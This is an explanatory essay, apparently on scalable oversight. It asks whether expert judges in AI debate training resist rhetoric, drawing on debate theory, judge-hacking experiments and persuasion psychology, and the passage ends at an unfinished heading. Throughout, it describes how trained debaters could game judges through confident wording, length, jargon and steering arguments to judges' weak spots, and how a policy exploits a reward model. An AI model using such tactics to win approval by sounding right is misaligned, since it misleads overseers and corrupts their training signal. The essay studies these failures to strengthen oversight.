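# Does domain expertise protect debate judges from rhetoric?

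## Why debate training depends on who judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, by themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The method is meant to address a weakness in training on human approval. Asking people which outputs they prefer works as long as they can tell good outputs from bad ones, but when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice, their approval rewards the flaw. A second system rewarded for finding the flaw and showing it to them might correct this.

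Debate training depends on the judge's verdict. If judges decide by how an argument sounds, training will produce systems that sound right, whether or not they are right. An obvious precaution is to appoint judges who know the subject, on the assumption that rhetoric about bridges is less likely to sway an engineer than a layperson.

### From a question to a reward

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Both debaters are usually copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do.

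Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to consider everything about every destination, because two strong opponents will have focused on the points that decide the question. The scheme depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

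The paper also gives the idea a mathematical form, with a function *H* in place of the judge. *H* reads a question *q* and whatever the debaters have said, and returns yes or no. A judge without help computes *H*(*q*). With one debater, the answer is yes if some argument *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) come out as yes. With an opponent, the first debater needs an argument that survives every possible reply *y*:

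∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, even though *H* stays a quick computation. But the theorem lets the mathematician choose *H* to suit the problem, and nobody can choose a human judge that way. If a real judge accepts some well-phrased falsehood whatever the opponent replies, that falsehood satisfies the formula just as a sound argument would, and a strong debater can be expected to find it.

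Human judging is slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues propose training a second model, called a reward model, to predict human verdicts and then using it to score most of the debates. The reward model learns any bias the human judges share, along with their good judgment.

A judge's preference for firm wording can change how debaters write, as an invented example shows. Two debaters are arguing over whether an old retaining wall will stand another winter. One draft reads, "The footing is untested, but the drainage survey suggests that the wall will probably hold." Another reads, "The footing is untested, but the drainage survey leaves no doubt that the wall will hold." Both report the same two facts. Suppose that when a firm draft meets an equally well-supported hedged one, the judge unknowingly favors the firm one and picks it 60 times in 100. Training rewards wins, so firm wording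 becomes more common in the next batch of debates, whether or not the wall would hold. After enough batches, both debaters always write firmly and neither gains an advantage from it, but the judge is worse informed than before because hedges no longer mark the weak inferences.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The judge was a weaker language model that they kept fixed. They sampled it eight times per debate and rewarded each role with its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. This is judge hacking,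 which means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. When critiques were capped at 150 words or fewer, debate did better than training without a critic. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the correct answers for longer, and the solver's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. Kenton and colleagues still think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters.

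### Changing the judge instead

A word limit constrains the debaters, but it also cuts off explanations that would have helped the judge. The alternative is to choose or train judges to resist rhetoric. One way is to select people with domain expertise, meaning tested knowledge and practice in the subject of the question. Another is debiasing training, which is instruction or practice meant to reduce a known bias, in this case a weakness for rhetoric.

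When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they listed interventions to use if ordinary people judge too badly, including giving more weight to people who judge well and teaching people to judge better. They were worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The partial predictors of this bias that they mention are cognitive ability and open-mindedness, neither of which is knowledge of a subject.

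Choosing judges by subject expertise is practical because universities and professions have already taught and examined the candidates. But it departs from the original conception of debate. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the method, compared the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses, who does not know the subject and is not supposed to need to. The method is also meant for debaters that know more than any judge, so even a specialist would eventually be in the juror's position.

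### Being right and being moved

A presentation cue is a feature of an argument that can change without changing the evidence, such as fluency, jargon, length, confidence or a named authority. The cue effect is how far verdicts shift towards a side when its argument gains such a cue but the evidence stays the same. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer.

To measure judges' susceptibility to a cue separately from their accuracy, an experimenter has to give the cue to the true side in some debates and the false side in others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did this with debates about detective stories whose culprits were known, and found that verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had the cue. If they had given the cue only to the true side, the same susceptibility would have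 looked like an improvement in accuracy.

They measure the shift as half the difference between the verdicts with the cue on one side and the verdicts with it on the other. The results below are for three invented judges who each see the cue equally often on either side.

| Judge | Right when the cue is on the true side | Right when the cue is on the false side | Accuracy | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
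| Layperson | 65% | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Expert | 90% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The expert is more accurate than the layperson whichever argument contains the cue, but the cue shifts the expert's judgment twice as much. Both can be true because knowledge gives the expert reasons for the right answer, yet an expert may still give extra credit to an argument that sounds like a colleague's. Resistance to rhetoric isn't enough to make a judge useful, since a judge who decided by tossing a coin would be unaffected by rhetoric too.

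A small cue effect can also mislead. Liu and colleagues model each verdict as a baseline leaning plus a push from the cue, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing a side). The same push of 0.4 moves a judge who is otherwise at 50% by about 10 points, but a judge who is already right 95% of the time by only about 2. An expert tested on textbook questions would therefore look well protected even if the wording shifted their log-odds as much as a layperson's. Most of that apparent protection would disappear on questions at the edge of the expert's knowledge, which are the questions people want debate for.

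The cue effect is a bigger problem for training than random mistakes are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes systematic error from noise in human answers, which a protocol can overcome by sampling enough of them. If a panel errs at random one time in five, its mistakes average out over many verdicts and the training signal is still usable. The signal is much worse if the panel errs equally often but does so when the false side is better written, because training can make the false side better written.

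A judge may answer correctly after a debate because they already knew the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that accuracy after a debate cannot be credited to the debate unless someone recorded what the judge believed at the start. The problem is worst with experts, who are chosen for what they already know. It has probably affected published results too. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work on simple methods of helping people check AI output and concludes that the evaluators' own knowledge, which the models lacked, likely contributed to the good results. This knowledge advantage shrinks as models improve.

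### The threshold and the "superjudges"

The question of who should judge goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI. Language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, so the paper proposed having people play both debaters and the judge, and studying the judge directly.

An earlier informal test of debate used questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, over whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, the lay judge believed the lying debater because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never realised it. Letting the judge ask questions throughout fixed the problem in the next attempt. Subject knowledge should prevent that kind of misunderstanding, but it is much less clear that it prevents the mistake in the retaining-wall example, where the judge understands the question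 but prefers the more firmly worded answer.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. If a judge gives up biases when a debater exposes them, training could produce unbiased debates, but if the judge likes having biases confirmed, debaters would become skilled at confirming them. If that is right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) had already suggested, based on the PSPACE result, that beyond some level of judge performance only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. Irving and Askell call their own version an intuition that might fail. The range of ability between success and failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary by question, so that even strong judges fall below it on many questions.

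If judges must be above some threshold of ability, the practical task is to get them there. Irving and Askell hoped to "find, train, or assemble" superjudges, by analogy with superforecasters, amateurs in a forecasting tournament who predicted world events better than many professionals. They split the task into questions that need separate experiments. Three bear directly on the choice between selecting and training judges: whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones, preferably without a source of truth to check them against; whether the ability to judge carries over from one domain to another; and whether people can learn to judge better.

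Irving and Askell warn against assuming that expert credentials identify good debate judges. They note that domain expertise may be quite different from what makes a good judge, and that the evidence is mixed. Expertise seems to reduce bias, yet "expert" political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They also separate judging ability from knowledge. Expertise in one field often doesn't transfer to others, but skill at evaluating arguments might. If it does, one course of training could prepare a judge for many subjects, whereas selecting judges for their expertise means finding new experts for each subject. This difference matters because Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people to judge debates and answer questions.

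Whether domain expertise protects debate judges from rhetoric is still an open question. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem and credits Irving and Askell's paper for its list of sub-problems. One of those sub-problems complicates the case for ignoring presentation altogether. Non-experts can use the tone, confidence or crispness of an expert's message to judge how far to trust it, so these cues may carry real information. It is unclear whether they would remain informative once debaters are rewarded for sounding confident.

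### What would have to be true

Most experiments on experts use arguments that nobody has optimised against them. In debate training, the debaters adapt while the judge does not change, so Irving and Askell ask for judges to face debaters who have learned to win. A few months earlier, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had also questioned whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Liu and colleagues do not settle this question, since they told their debaters which cues to use and did not test whether training would discover those cues.

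The one machine experiment in the 2018 paper suggests what happens when debaters adapt to a judge. The judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns picking the pixels, each having committed to a digit in advance and searching for the best moves against that particular judge. The errors were scattered with random pixels, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only non-blank pixels. Even so, expert judges could likewise become more accurate overall while their remaining errors concentrate at their weak spots.

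Choosing experts can therefore replace training judges only if three separate claims hold:

1. Experts are more often right than laypeople when they judge arguments in their own subject.
2. Experts show a smaller cue effect than laypeople, including on questions that they find hard.
3. The protection survives debaters trained against those same experts.

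## Theories of how knowledge changes the pull of presentation

By the late 1970s, decades of psychology experiments on persuasion had produced inconsistent results. An expert speaker sometimes persuaded people more than a non-expert did, sometimes less, and sometimes equally well. Two theories explained this by proposing that people form opinions in two ways, and that their knowledge affects which one they use. Both theories imply that domain expertise should shrink the cue effect, but they also describe conditions under which it shouldn't, some of which are normal in debate.

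### Weighing arguments and leaning on cues

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which a person thinks carefully about the merits of the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which a simple cue, such as an attractive or expert speaker, changes the person's mind without that scrutiny. In their example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates their own taxes under the new rules, while another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

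How much people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when an issue affects them personally, for example. Ability depends on distractions, how comprehensible the message is and how much they know about the topic. Petty and Cacioppo propose that as motivation or ability falls, people scrutinize the arguments less and cues matter relatively more. Someone who badly wants the right answer but cannot follow the arguments may have to rely on the source's credibility.

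Chaiken (1980) similarly distinguished systematic processing, in which people examine the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply learned rules of thumb to easily noticed cues. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) gives "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength" as examples of these rules. In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a policy. Students who expected to discuss the policy later responded to the arguments and ignored whether the administrator was likeable. Students who expected to discuss something else did the reverse.

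The heuristic-systematic model also holds that people prefer to think as little as possible but want to reach a certain level of confidence. If a rule of thumb makes them confident enough, they stop there. Otherwise, they start examining the arguments, provided they are able to.

Under either theory, expert judges should be less influenced by cues than equally motivated laypeople. Experts have more knowledge to check an argument against, so they are better able to examine the evidence, and people who examine the evidence give less weight to cues.

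According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the general theory's central prediction, although critics complain that the theory is so flexible that it is hard to falsify. But that prediction covers motivation as well as ability, so support for it is only indirect evidence about knowledge.

### An experiment on knowledge and length

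Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) tested the prediction about knowledge directly in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about environmental preservation and another two minutes to list relevant things they had done. They split the students into three groups by how much they listed. One to two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation, a view most of the students opposed.

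The interview came in four versions. Its three arguments were either strong, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with support such as the opinion of a friend's father. They were also either long, at about 160 words each, or roughly half that length with essentially the same information, so length was a presentation cue in the sense used here. The differences below are between the groups' average ratings on 15-point scales.

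| Readers' knowledge | Extra persuasion from longer text | Extra persuasion from stronger arguments | Extra expertise credited to the speaker for longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The opinions fit the theory well. Padding the text shifted the opinions of the least knowledgeable readers by 1.5 points and those of the most knowledgeable by almost nothing. Only the most knowledgeable were significantly more persuaded by good arguments than by bad ones. The benefit was also specific to the topic. Wood and colleagues found that the students' knowledge of a different subject, psychological research, did not predict opinion change.

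The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, though. Each version of the interview had only 8 to 14 readers from each knowledge group. Length had a significant effect only among the least knowledgeable readers, but a direct test of whether the groups responded differently to length was not significant (*p* < .17). The study also measured knowledge by counting what students could list, which is not the same as testing their expertise.

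The ratings of the speaker are less encouraging for expert judges. Readers overall thought the speaker more expert when his text was longer, and this tendency was largest among the most knowledgeable readers. The difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, so it does not show that knowledge made readers more impressed by length. But the knowledgeable readers clearly were not immune to length. Wood and colleagues suggest that these readers noticed it, and that their analysis of the arguments then overrode it. If so, the protection depends on that analysis producing a clear enough answer.

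Knowledgeable readers also changed their opinions less overall. Kallgren and Wood (1986), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of attitude-behavior consistency*, describe this as a general pattern, in which people with a lot of stored knowledge rely on it even when they meet new ideas. Relying on it is useful when the new idea is wrong. But a debate judge is supposed to learn from the debaters, and one whose opinion hardly changes will resist good arguments along with the rhetoric.

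### When knowledge should fail to protect

Knowledge helps only if the judge uses it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list time pressure and low personal relevance among the conditions in which people tend to judge by cues alone. An engineer who reads fifty debate transcripts about hypothetical walls in one afternoon knows enough to check each argument but has little time or reason to do so.

Expertise could even lead judges to check less. In the heuristic-systematic model, people make more effort the further their confidence falls below the level they want, and experts often feel confident early. A layperson who is lost may read the transcript twice, whereas an expert who recognises the type of problem may feel sure after the opening statements. Raising the level of confidence judges want, for instance by auditing a sample of their verdicts, should make them check more, but it would not help with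 arguments that are too hard for them.

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, studied what careful readers do when the arguments don't settle the question. Participants read a favourable description of an invented telephone answering machine. Some believed it came from *Consumer Reports*, an independent product-testing magazine, and others from a promotional pamphlet by the retailer Kmart. The description's arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. To give half the participants a reason to read carefully, the experimenters told them that their opinions would count heavily and that the product would be sold in their area.

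Unmotivated participants followed the source, whatever the arguments. Motivated participants followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak and pointed the opposite way from the source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source swayed motivated participants too. According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, it affected their opinions directly and also changed what they thought while reading, so that the same description prompted more favourable thoughts when it seemed to come from the credible source.

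That second effect is more troubling for debate. A contest between two strong debaters will often look ambiguous to the judge, since each side has made the best case it can. The judge could read every line carefully, write a page of technical reasons and still have been swayed by a cue. Asking judges to explain their verdicts would not reliably expose the problem, because the cue has already affected the explanation. The experiment shows that effort alone is not enough when the evidence is mixed, but it does not show how much knowledge would have helped, because no participant was, or could have been, an expert on the XT-100.

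Knowledge can also serve the wrong goal, that of protecting an opinion one already holds. In the heuristic-systematic model, the wish to do this is called defence motivation. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that people in this state choose rules of thumb that suit them, trusting an expert who agrees with them and finding a reason to distrust one who doesn't, usually while believing that they are being open-minded. In *Working Knowledge, Cognitive Processing, and Attitudes*, Biek, Wood and Chaiken (1996) consider knowledge in relation to what determines bias. Someone who knows a lot can find more objections to an unwelcome argument, and in the preservation experiment the most knowledgeable readers wrote down the most negative thoughts. But they still told strong arguments from weak ones, so they were not simply defending their opinions. A specialist who has spent a career on one side of a scientific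 dispute might find it harder to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

### Ease, confidence and trained intuition

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single-route rival to the two-route theories, in which people handle easy and hard information by the same process. On this view, a cue is evidence that is easy to use, and its weight depends on how relevant the person thinks it is. Knowledge could then increase the weight of some cues. For example, a citation of the design code may impress an engineer who has learned that competent colleagues cite it, but mean nothing to a layperson.

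Fluency, the ease with which a reader takes something in, could work in a similar way. Familiar words, clear sentences and repetition make a claim easier to process, and people tend to read that ease as a sign of truth. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a general mechanism that would produce this effect, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, when people are asked to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at four, they pick grades about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. A judge could likewise answer "Did this argument make sense as I read it?" instead of "Is this argument sound?"

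Knowledge has two opposite effects on how strongly presentation sways a judge. An expert who can tell directly whether an argument is correct does not need to rely on how well it is presented. But experts also read technical prose more easily than other people do, so a false argument written in a field's usual language may feel more natural to a specialist than to a layperson. Theory does not settle which effect is larger, so the question has to be answered by experiments on fluency and jargon.

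Listeners also learn to treat confidence as a sign of competence, because people who know what they are talking about often sound sure. Kahneman and Klein explain that this sign is unreliable because people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is rather than how good it is. Several pieces of weak evidence that point the same way can therefore make someone surer than strong but mixed evidence would. Such people then present their conclusions too assertively, and others believe them more than they should. A debater can create the same impression without believing the argument, by repeating one weak point in several forms and leaving out whatever complicates it.

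Experts in some fields may have especially good reason to trust a confident colleague. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes, tend to resist giving judgments outside their competence. If an engineer's colleagues speak confidently only when they know the answer, the engineer learns to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. That habit would make the engineer easier to mislead when judging debaters, who are trained to sound confident whether or not they know the answer.

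Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Klein studied successful decisions by firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree about experts but came to agree that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect infections in infants before blood tests did, partly from signs opposite to those seen in adults. But experienced political forecasters did no better than newspaper readers at long-range predictions, because the events were too complex for anyone to predict. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

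These conditions apply to each task separately, so a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. In one of their examples, auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse with soft data such as signs of fraud. Similarly, a structural engineer has had years of feedback about structures but probably very little about which of two well-written arguments was meant to mislead. If judging debates is a separate skill, subject expertise will not automatically provide it.

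Practice at judging could supply that skill, but only if judges find out when they were wrong, which they can't do on questions whose answers nobody knows. Checking a verdict against other experts might make matters worse if they all respond to the same cue. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations where feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by examining the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the hunches seem correct.

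### A model of knowledge and cues

A version of Liu and colleagues' log-odds model separates what a judge knows from how much a cue weighs with them. Let *P* be the probability of a correct verdict, and let

logit *P* = *k* + *bx*

where logit *P* is the log-odds of being right, *k* is the judge's grasp of the evidence in this debate, and *b* is the weight the judge gives to the cue. The variable *x* is +1 when the cue is on the true side and −1 when it is on the false side. All the numbers here are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

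Suppose that *b* is 0.35 for everyone. The cue then multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.4 when it is on the true side and divides them by about 1.4 when it is on the false side. A layperson with *k* = 0.4 has log-odds of 0.75 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, and so is right 67.9% and 51.2% of the time. The cue effect is half the difference, or 8.3 points. An expert with *k* = 2 has log-odds of 2.35 and 1.65, and is right 91.3% and 83.9% of the time, for a cue effect of 3.7 points.

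| Judge | *k* | *b* | Right, cue on true side | Right, cue on false side | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 0.4 | 0.35 | 67.9% | 51.2% | 8.3 points |
| Expert, familiar question | 2 | 0.35 | 91.3% | 83.9% | 3.7 points |
| Expert, hard question | 0.4 | 0.35 | 67.9% | 51.2% | 8.3 points |
| Expert with half the cue weight, hard question | 0.4 | 0.175 | 64.0% | 55.6% | 4.2 points |
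| Expert who is firmly wrong | −2 | 0.35 | 16.1% | 8.7% | 3.7 points |

On familiar questions, the expert's cue effect is less than half the layperson's, even though their cue weights are the same. When a question is hard enough to reduce the expert's *k* to 0.4, the effect returns in full. The last row shows a specialist whose prior view is mistaken. This judge looks as resistant to rhetoric as the good expert but is wrong most of the time.

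An experimenter can recover the cue weight *b* by converting both success rates to log-odds and halving the difference. For the invented layperson in the earlier table, who was right 65% and 55% of the time, the weight is about 0.21. For the expert, who was right 90% and 70% of the time, it is about 0.67. The expert's cue effect was twice the layperson's in percentage points, but the expert's cue weight is more than three times as large.

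Holding *b* constant is a simplification. If the dual-process theories are right, *b* falls as a judge's grasp of the evidence improves, so experts actually give cues less weight on questions they understand. But the theories also imply that *b* rises again when the arguments become too hard to follow. An expert would then lose the protection of a high *k* and a low *b* at once. Debiasing training might do better on such questions if it lowers *b* directly, as in the fourth row, whether or not the judge has mastered the subject.

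### Searching for the judge's weak points

Debaters adapt to the judge, so an average over cues that researchers chose in advance can understate the danger. Suppose nine of ten cues have no effect on experts and the tenth has a weight of 0.8. On questions where *k* is 2, an experiment that averaged over all ten would measure a cue effect of less than one point. If debaters had discovered the tenth cue and used it, the effect would be 8.7 points, slightly more than the layperson's in the table.

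Debaters can also influence which questions decide a debate. If an expert's *k* is 0.4 on one question in five and 2 on the rest, the average cue effect with *b* = 0.35 is 4.6 points. A debater who could always steer the argument to the questions where the expert is weakest would raise the average to 8.3 points, without any change in the expert.

Greater knowledge in the judge does not necessarily make substance a better use of the debater's effort either. Suppose *x* can vary continuously instead of being on or off, and an honest debater can either explain the evidence better, which raises *k*, or polish the presentation, which raises *x*. The chance of winning rises at a rate of *P*(1 − *P*) with *k* and *bP*(1 − *P*) with *x*. Expertise shrinks both rates in the same proportion, so their ratio is still *b*. With *b* = 0.35, polishing is the better choice whenever a unit of polish takes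 less than 35% of the effort of a unit of explanation. Rewording a paragraph usually takes much less effort than finding a better argument.

A reward model fitted to expert verdicts makes it easier for a policy (the model in training) to find phrasings that win, because the policy can try enormous numbers of them without tiring the experts. The reward model may also make errors on arguments unlike those the experts judged. Because the experts no longer read most of the outputs, they have little chance to notice when a new style starts to win. Length was one such style in the mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge was a language model.

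The main reason to expect better from debate is that each debater faces an opponent. If both debaters learn the same cue, their advantages cancel, and the verdict again depends on the evidence. A good rebuttal can also raise *k* by showing the judge a flaw they had missed. This defence is weaker when the honest side cannot match the cue. A debater who reports real uncertainty can't sound as sure as one who pretends to be certain, and a true account with several exceptions may never read as smoothly as a false one with none. Adding experts to the panel helps only if they have different weaknesses, and people who trained in the same field have often learned to trust the same signs of competence.

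## Experiments in which experts and laypeople judge the same argument

Experiments seem to conflict on whether presentation sways experts. Irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying to students but not to neuroscientists, yet management professors think less of a study when its conclusions are rewritten in plain English. Most of the disagreement can be explained by whether the experts could check what they were judging in the time they had. When they could, more knowledgeable judges were usually less affected by presentation, but experts who couldn't check seem to have relied on it, as theories of persuasion predict.

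### Neuroscience that explains nothing

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one only restated the result, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants read versions that also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry seen in brain scans, which locates the effect in the brain but doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

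Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, summarise an earlier experiment in which 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rated explanations. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience.

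These neuroscientists were in an ideal position to check the explanations, because each explanation was a few sentences long and neuroscientists know what a link to the frontal lobe can and can't show.

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people at six levels of expertise. Each person rated up to four explanations, one of each kind. The neuroscience was now in a separate sentence, so the rest of the wording stayed the same. The effect of the neuroscience shrank as expertise rose (*p* < .001). The model behind this result measures the effect in log-odds of giving a higher rating instead of a lower one, and the estimates below follow from its coefficients.

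| Highest level of expertise | People | Effect of the neuroscience sentence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 1.01 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 0.70 |
| General university degree | 112 | 0.39 |
| Natural science degree | 73 | 0.09 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | −0.22 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in those fields | 51 | −0.53 |

The sentence multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 among people without a high school diploma and cut them by about 40% among the most senior neuroscientists. The model assumes that each step up in expertise changes the effect by the same amount, so the real pattern may be less smooth. The expertise scale also combines general level of education with knowledge of neuroscience, so the trend alone can't show which of the two protects people.

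An expert who marks down a sound explanation because it contains a pointless sentence is not quite immune to rhetoric, since they are still responding to something other than the reasoning. This would probably do little harm in debate training, because debaters would learn to leave such sentences out.

Väth and colleagues had predicted that experts would distinguish good explanations from bad ones more sharply than laypeople, but expertise made no significant difference. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap on a seven-point scale. Some researchers with years of academic experience gave two or three points to explanations that only repeated the finding. Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own field.

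Other experts have done better. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. That gap is about three times as wide, but the comparison is loose because the materials and participants differed.

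Irrelevant neuroscience has a fairly small effect on how laypeople judge explanations, which leaves less for expertise to protect against. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild but highly significant effect. Several studies they cite, including Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins's *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), found that length alone does not explain it. But *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that failed to reproduce a broader version of the effect, in which irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation, makes the explanation more satisfying.

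Small samples are another reason for caution. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge in class, on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad explanation's average hardly changed. This differs from the 2008 result for students. The yearly averages varied so much that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings. Chance could therefore account for much of a finding based on 22 students or 48 experts, even if they rated more than one item.

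### An equation in the wrong paper

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested a different cue on 200 American adults, all with postgraduate degrees, whom he recruited through an online labour market. They rated two real abstracts from 0 to 100 for research quality. One described food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

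Each abstract contained the equation for half the participants, so differences in quality between the two abstracts roughly cancel out, leaving the number of points the equation added.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

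The gain differed reliably by field (*p* = .006). Among people with degrees in the humanities, social science or "other" fields, a significant majority of those who had a preference favored the abstract with the equation. For the mathematics and science group, the reported spread of ratings implies a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly −6 to 3 points, so the equation may still have had a small effect on them. Eriksson also counts medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but that group had only 16 people, and its interval of about −5 to 11 is too wide to show whether there was one.

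The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so people with humanities and social science degrees were the closest to the subject, but they still gave credit for the equation. The people who resisted it had scientific or technical training but no particular reason to know about foraging or prisons. Their knowledge of equations seems to have protected them.

Choosing debate judges by subject is a problem because debaters can use evidence from other fields. A sociologist is the natural judge for a debate about prisons, but may be a layperson when a debater supports a claim with a regression, a brain scan or a legal citation. The physicist Alan Sokal exploited a similar gap in expertise when he submitted a deliberately nonsensical paper on quantum gravity to *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, whose editors published it in 1996.

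The equation raised ratings at least as much among people who said they had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so general experience of reading research did not reduce its effect. The categories are broad, though, and "humanities or social science" includes many people who know nothing about foragers. Most participants had a master's degree instead of a doctorate, and they reported their own qualifications. Eriksson acknowledges that the groups might differ in something other than mathematical training.

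Research on laypeople helps explain why an unintelligible addition would impress anyone. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, in which jargon made explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Laypeople assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. That assumption is reasonable when the scientist is honest, because honest scientists normally use a technical term to add something to the explanation. A specialist can check whether the term fills the gap, but the experiments did not include specialists, so they can't show how often specialists check.

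### Dr. Fox and his audience

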